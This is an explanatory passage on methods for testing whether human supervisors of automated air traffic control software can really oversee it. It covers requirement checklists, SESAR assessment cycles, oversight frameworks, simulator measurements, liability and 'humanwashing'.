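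Independence also matters. EASA regulates control centres that other organisations run, but the FAA both runs and regulates American air traffic control. The FAA chose SMART, promised savings from it and now has to assess whether it is safe. A separate office inside the FAA oversees the safety of its air traffic services. That office would be well placed to publish SMART's forecasting errors and the results of tests on managers.

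The FAA's approach is defensible for planning tools but would not be for software that separates aircraft, because a mistake there takes effect in minutes and the older system can't take the traffic back. The FAA has not stated the point at which a planning tool becomes software of that kind. SMART's companion data system already supports rerouting flights around storms in real time. If managers let such changes take effect unless someone objects, the software will have moved from advising to acting, and from EASA's level 1 to level 2, perhaps through an ordinary update. The FAA could decide now that any such shift needs a new safety assessment, with new evidence about the people who are supposed to object.

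## Methods for judging whether the human role is real

EASA expects applicants to show that the human role in their system is workable. Because a company seeking approval has an incentive to conclude that it is, an assessor needs methods that can also show when it is not. These methods range from lists of questions to simulator measurements, and they are easier to compare when applied to a single example.

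Suppose a control centre wants software to separate the routine flights in a cruising sector, and calls its design human-centric. The software sends clearances by data link and can handle 24 aircraft at once. One supervisor, a licensed controller, watches the display, takes over any flight that stops being routine, and can override any clearance. Without the software, the supervisor could manage about 15 aircraft.

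### A list of 165 requirements

Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, set out 165 requirements for AI that works with pilots or controllers, phrased as questions for the design team. Kirwan works for EUROCONTROL and wrote them for HAIKU, an EU research project. They fall into eight areas, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. The table applies them to the imagined system. (The counts add up to 167, not 165.)

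| Area | Number | Example | Answer for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do users help to identify hazards? | Yes, if the centre invites them |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | If the AI hands over unexpectedly, does the person have enough information to take control safely? | Unknown without a test |
| Sense-making | 44 | In an emergency, can the person still follow what the AI is doing and why? | Unknown without a test |
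| Communication | 21 | Do users know the limits of the AI's language abilities? | Not applicable |
| Teamwork | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to recover if the AI fails? | No |
| Errors and failures | 13 | Can the person check the true situation on displays that don't depend on the AI? | Yes, if the ordinary radar picture stays on screen |
| Competencies and training | 18 | New skills and training needs | Too early to say |
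| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and wellbeing | Too early to say |

Asking the teamwork question reveals a serious flaw before anyone builds anything. If the software stops with 24 aircraft in the sector, one person who can manage only 15 has to take over all of them. DLR's design for a lone controller has the same problem.

Between December 2023 and January 2025, Kirwan tried the list on three prototypes, usually spending a full day with each design team. One helps a lone pilot recover from a shock, such as a lightning strike, by highlighting the instrument that needs attention. Another suggests up to three airports for a diverted airliner in less than a minute, a search that takes a crew 12 to 15 minutes. The third sequences landings and take-offs at an airport with one runway, and its changes take effect automatically if the controller does nothing for a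 short time.

The review of the lightning-strike assistant raised 27 issues. In response, the team refined how the display shows whether the assistant is on, added spoken guidance and workload measures, and considered whether the highlighting could interfere with other alarms. All three teams found the exercise useful. Kirwan didn't compare it with an ordinary design review, so some of the problems might have come up anyway.

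The recorded answers are less convincing than the list of issues. When asked whether people trust the AI without trusting it too much, the teams answered yes because the pilots and controllers knew they were using prototypes. That is weak evidence of how much a supervisor would trust the finished product after watching it work perfectly for a year. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, applied an earlier version with 160 questions to the runway assistant. They answered yes when asked if the display makes clear when a problem is over, although some participants had missed the arrows that show it.

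This is partly because a human factors specialist leads the review and answers its questions with the designer, an AI developer and at least one user. This group is good at finding problems because each member knows things the others don't, but it is less suited to approving its own work. It also can't answer most questions about training and staffing early on, so skills tend to come up when the design has become expensive to change.

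Kirwan and colleagues supplemented the questions with diagrams of the information the person and the software each have at every moment, then worked through disturbances. In one, the connection between the software and the display fails, leaving an outdated landing order on the screen. The Zurich controller in 2002 had a similar problem with his conflict alert. In another, a new controller takes over and has to understand the software's current plan immediately, so the team recommended including the plan in the handover briefing. Both disturbances would be more dangerous in the imagined system, where the software controls most of the aircraft.

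### SESAR's human performance case and HUCAN

SESAR projects already have to assess human performance, using a standard process that covers roles and responsibilities, the human-machine interface, teamwork and communication, and the transition to normal operations. The team builds a case by breaking each claim into smaller ones and attaching evidence. For example, the claim that the supervisor can take over in time depends on the supervisor noticing the alert, understanding the traffic and finishing the first clearance before two aircraft get too close. A good case makes missing evidence easy to see, but its quality still depends on what the team accepts as evidence. A comfortable workload rating, for instance, would not support any of those three smaller claims.

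HUCAN, another SESAR project, tried to connect this work to certification. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, propose a cycle that a team repeats as its design matures:

1. Agree on the objectives, the scope and what would count as unacceptable performance.
2. Describe the whole system, including people's tasks and responsibilities.
3. List what can vary or go wrong, from slow reactions to equipment failures.
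4. Combine these into critical scenarios.
5. Assess each scenario for safety, human factors, liability and other concerns.
6. Weigh the results together, and change the design if necessary.
7. If the results are too uncertain, improve the data or the method and assess again.

For the imagined system, step 4 might produce a scenario in which a storm arrives during a shift change while the data link is slow. A team that assessed the three disturbances separately could conclude that the supervisor can cope with each, and never discover that the supervisor can't cope with all three at once. The cycle also lets an assessor answer "we don't know yet", which a yes-or-no checklist discourages.

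HUCAN offers 15 assessment methods for these steps. The project also compared EASA's guidance on AI with SESAR's project handbook and found that each lacks something the other has. SESAR has a structured way to assess human factors, whereas EASA's guidance has no standard method and no performance indicators specific to AI. EASA wants evidence that developers trained a model properly, but SESAR has no equivalent process. Lanzi and colleagues also suggest that SESAR add measures of how good an AI's explanations are. Currently, a team could follow SESAR's whole handbook and still lack evidence that EASA needs, or satisfy EASA with measures of human performance that it chose itself.

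An expert group that included EASA thought the approach was sound, but developers found the process hard to apply and asked for practical guidelines. Nobody has yet shown that the approach catches bad designs that other reviews miss.

An earlier review from the same project explains why the method was needed. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, found that new certification methods have a "human gap" because they treat matters such as trust and accountability as general principles instead of things to check. They also found that developers know much more than regulators about a system's limits. An assessor of the imagined system could reduce that imbalance by asking the developer for the hundred situations in which the software's forecasts were worst and basing the test scenarios on them.

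EHRA, a project from a 2025 SESAR call, plans a method for levels 3 and 4, which include the imagined system. According to CORDIS, it aims to measure how advanced automation affects vigilance, fatigue, workload, awareness and cognitive skills in civil and military control, and to find gaps in the rules on liability, licensing, certification and insurance. These are still aims. Skills will be the hardest item to measure in short simulations. Kirwan suggests simulations that run for months, which would be expensive but would give regulators evidence much closer to what they need.

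### Two ways to define control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions that any method for judging the human role should look for. The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter for them. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

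Suppose a pilot in the imagined sector reports a seriously ill passenger and asks for the shortest route. A controller would see this as a reason to move other aircraft out of the way. If the software treats the request like any other, it fails the tracking condition, however well it keeps aircraft apart. It may also fail the tracing condition, because the supervisor feels responsible but doesn't understand why the software turns an aircraft, while the engineer who does understand has never thought of the traffic as their responsibility.

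The centre could fix both problems without giving the supervisor anything to do. It could program the software to prioritise medical flights, and appoint a technical director who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. The system would then arguably be under meaningful human control even with no supervisor present. The theory is therefore useful for drone traffic, which people can govern through rules, but a centre can't use it to show that the supervisor has a meaningful job.

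*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the person overseeing the AI. It judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In *handover*, the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person notices when the AI is wrong and decides whether to override it. In *synergy*, the person corrects the AI's mistakes and leaves its good decisions alone, ideally so well that the person and the AI together outperform either alone.

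A supervisor can intervene effectively only if five conditions hold: the information is available, the supervisor notices it, interprets it correctly, and has the authority and skill to act, and the action is feasible at that moment. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold together only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Checking that the supervisor has an override button tests only part of the fourth condition.

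Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for air traffic control. In their example, controllers can switch off a faulty AI function and return to manual methods, and situations in which people can't oversee the system are "almost unheard of". This description is fair for tools that advise a controller who could do the work alone, but it is false for the imagined system whenever there are more than 15 aircraft. A team that filled in the template honestly would have to record this.

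The template also covers people who work on slower timescales, such as engineers who study logs and staff who check compliance. They may catch things that a supervisor can't. If the software makes a particular mistake once a year in each sector, most supervisors will think it's a fluke. An engineer with the records of 50 sectors will see it about once a week. Some of the most effective oversight may therefore happen away from the control room, though it comes too late for the first aircraft affected.

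### What the measurements can show

Awareness probes test whether the supervisor is informed. In the best-known technique, SAGAT, experimenters freeze a simulation without warning, hide the displays and ask where the aircraft are and what will happen next. A supervisor who can place 18 of 24 aircraft, for example, scores 75%, but can place both aircraft in only 153 of the 276 possible pairs. The other 45% of pairs include at least one aircraft that the supervisor had lost track of.

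Testing supervisors with questions about the traffic may be too strict, because experienced controllers deliberately ignore aircraft that can't affect anything. It would be better to ask about the software's plan, such as which aircraft it will turn next and why. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the supervisor would act in time, and people who expect questions may pay more attention than they would on an ordinary shift.

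Workload ratings are easy to collect but can be misleading. If a supervisor rates an hour's work at 2 out of 10 for the first 55 minutes and 10 out of 10 for the last five, the average is only 2.7, even though those five minutes determine whether the job is possible. A low rating can also mean that the person has stopped paying attention. Kirwan expects AI to produce more long quiet periods broken by sudden peaks, so assessors should report the peak and how quickly it arrived.

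Takeover time is the most direct test of whether the supervisor has enough time. The clock should stop at the first *correct* clearance, since a fast but wrong one makes things worse. The test needs many trials. If 20 controllers each face one surprise failure and all recover in time, the true rate of failed recoveries could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1%, the centre would need 299 successes in a row. It can't get them by testing the same 20 people 15 times, because the failures would no longer be a surprise after the first few.

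Planted errors, the test suggested earlier for SMART's users, show whether the supervisor can tell unsafe clearances from safe ones, but the results depend heavily on how often the errors appear. Suppose a supervisor catches 90% of unsafe clearances and wrongly suspects 1% of safe ones. If one clearance in 20 is unsafe, 83% of the supervisor's interventions are right, compared with fewer than 1% if one in 10,000 is unsafe. In service, a conscientious supervisor would gradually learn that stepping in is nearly always a mistake. In a trial full of errors, the supervisor learns that stepping in is usually right, so the trial will overstate how well people do the real job.

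Override rates are the easiest measure to collect, because the system records them automatically, but they are hard to interpret alone. If a supervisor overrides one clearance in a thousand, the software may almost always be right, or the supervisor may not be looking. Planting errors in simulator sessions can help show which. Suppose supervisors caught 6 of 20 planted errors, or 30%, and in a year of service they overrode nine clearances that were unsafe. If they caught the same share in service, the software made about 30 unsafe clearances and they missed 21. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is very rough, and the true number of unsafe clearances could be from about 17 to 76. People are also likely to be more alert in a test, so the true number is probably higher than the estimate. Even so, the estimate is far more informative than the nine overrides alone.

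A further test is to run the same traffic and failures twice, once with the supervisor and once with the software alone. The difference in results is the supervisor's contribution, which may be negative. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and the combination tended to do worse where the AI was better than the person. Most of those studies were not about air traffic control, but they are a reason not to assume that adding a supervisor makes good software safer.

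If the supervisor makes no difference in this test, that casts doubt on the centre's claim to be human-centric. The supervisor may still be useful, because experimenters can include only failures they have thought of. Billings wanted people in command precisely because of the failures nobody had thought of.

Unless the centre repeats these measurements, they don't show whether the supervisor stays skilled. Every few months, each supervisor could control 15 aircraft without the software, and the centre could compare the result with their earlier runs.

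### Who takes the blame

An override button can make a supervisor's position worse by exposing them to blame for a system they barely control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person in this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies the idea to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, among other cases.

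Suppose the software in the imagined system clears an aircraft to climb because it has overestimated the climb rate. An alarm sounds two minutes before the aircraft loses separation from another. Giving a new clearance and waiting for the aircraft to respond takes about a minute and a half, as in the earlier storm example, so the supervisor has about 30 seconds to understand the problem and choose a solution. Controllers in the NASA blank-screen experiment took about 45 seconds on average. Yet the recording will show that the supervisor had two minutes' warning and a working override button, and failed to prevent the incident.

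Before any incident occurs, an assessor can write down, for each critical scenario, who could still change the outcome at each moment, how long that person would have to act, and who would be liable. If the supervisor would be liable for a period in which they couldn't have acted, the centre needs to change either the warning time or the liability.

The person closest to an accident doesn't always take all the blame. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers, and Spanish courts ordered the makers of the TCAS equipment to pay compensation. But those decisions took years, and an employee can't rely on a court to hold managers and manufacturers responsible.

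No single European law settles who pays when automated air traffic control causes an accident. Victims may have claims against the air traffic control company or the state under national law. They may also have a claim against the manufacturer if its product was defective, and they don't have to prove it was negligent. But the manufacturer can escape liability if the defect came from following mandatory rules, or if nobody could have discovered it with the scientific knowledge of the time. The second defence could matter a lot for software that learns from data. A revised directive, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product.

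The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, but withdrew it in 2025. According to Wilson and colleagues, the proposal left out systems in which a person played a part in the decision. That would have given companies a reason to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" whatever the person did.

Controllers also worry about prosecution. Kirwan points out that a court may ask them why they didn't recognise bad advice from an AI, or why they rejected good advice. European aviation law favours learning from honest mistakes over punishing them, but there is little precedent for mistakes that a person shares with software. Kirwan suggests arguing hypothetical cases in advance. The centre could hold a mock trial of the climbing aircraft case, with real lawyers, for much less than a simulator trial costs.

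Researchers have worked on liability for over a decade. *Liability and automation*, which describes a project that began in 2011, predicted that highly automated systems would make their own choices, usually under some human supervision, and raise new legal questions. The follow-up project produced a four-step procedure called the Legal Case, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *ALIAS II D0.11 Final Report*. In its description of HUCAN, the SESAR Joint Undertaking now accepts that designers must deal with liability "at the point of design".

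Lanzi and colleagues found that liability was especially uncertain where a system switches between full automation and shared control. If the imagined software makes a mistake at 14:02, hands the flight to the supervisor at 14:03, and the aircraft loses separation at 14:04, the company and the supervisor can plausibly blame each other. A rule like ICAO's for TCAS would settle most of that dispute in advance.

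### Humanwashing and its answer

Wilson and colleagues use the term *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, for language about human involvement that makes a system look better than it is. They mainly criticise the phrase "human in the loop". It originally described remote-controlled machines, whose sensors send information to a person who sends instructions back. People now also use it for somebody who only receives information, as when a colleague keeps them "in the loop". A company can therefore say a person is in the loop and let its customers assume the person is in control.

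The objection to the loop metaphor applies less to air traffic control than to software that assesses job applicants. A clearance changes an aircraft's path, the radar shows the change, and the controller responds. This is a loop in the original sense. But in the imagined system that loop runs through the software, and the supervisor mostly receives information about it. Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the person is supposed to have and what evidence there is for it. The centre describes its design as human-centric, but that does not answer either question.

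Their criticism could also apply to the assessment methods. A company could answer yes to most of Kirwan's questions, fill in a template, complete HUCAN's cycle and present the paperwork as proof that the human role is real. Wilson and colleagues cite the researcher Ben Green's argument that requirements for human oversight can make flawed algorithms seem legitimate. On this view, a weak test may be worse than none because it can make a bad design seem sound.

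Imperfect criteria can still expose bad designs. Gaube and colleagues intend their template to reveal flaws, and in a hiring example it showed that two people responsible for oversight might each leave the work to the other. For the imagined system, Kirwan's question about staffing, the template's entry on whether intervention is feasible and the timeline of the climbing aircraft all reveal serious problems without requiring a complete theory of human control.

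Both arguments are right, because a bad result from these methods is much stronger evidence than a good one. If there are too few people to recover from a failure, the design is unsafe whatever else the team has done well. If the answer to every question is yes, the team may have a good design or may have judged its own work generously. Written reviews are a good way to reject designs early and with little effort, but approval should depend on measurements that could have shown the design to be inadequate.

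The centre can make its claim harder to fake by deciding before the first trial what results would count against it. It could commit to adding a second controller, or limiting traffic to 15 aircraft, if any supervisor does not recover from a surprise failure in time. It could also have someone outside the project choose the failures and score the results.
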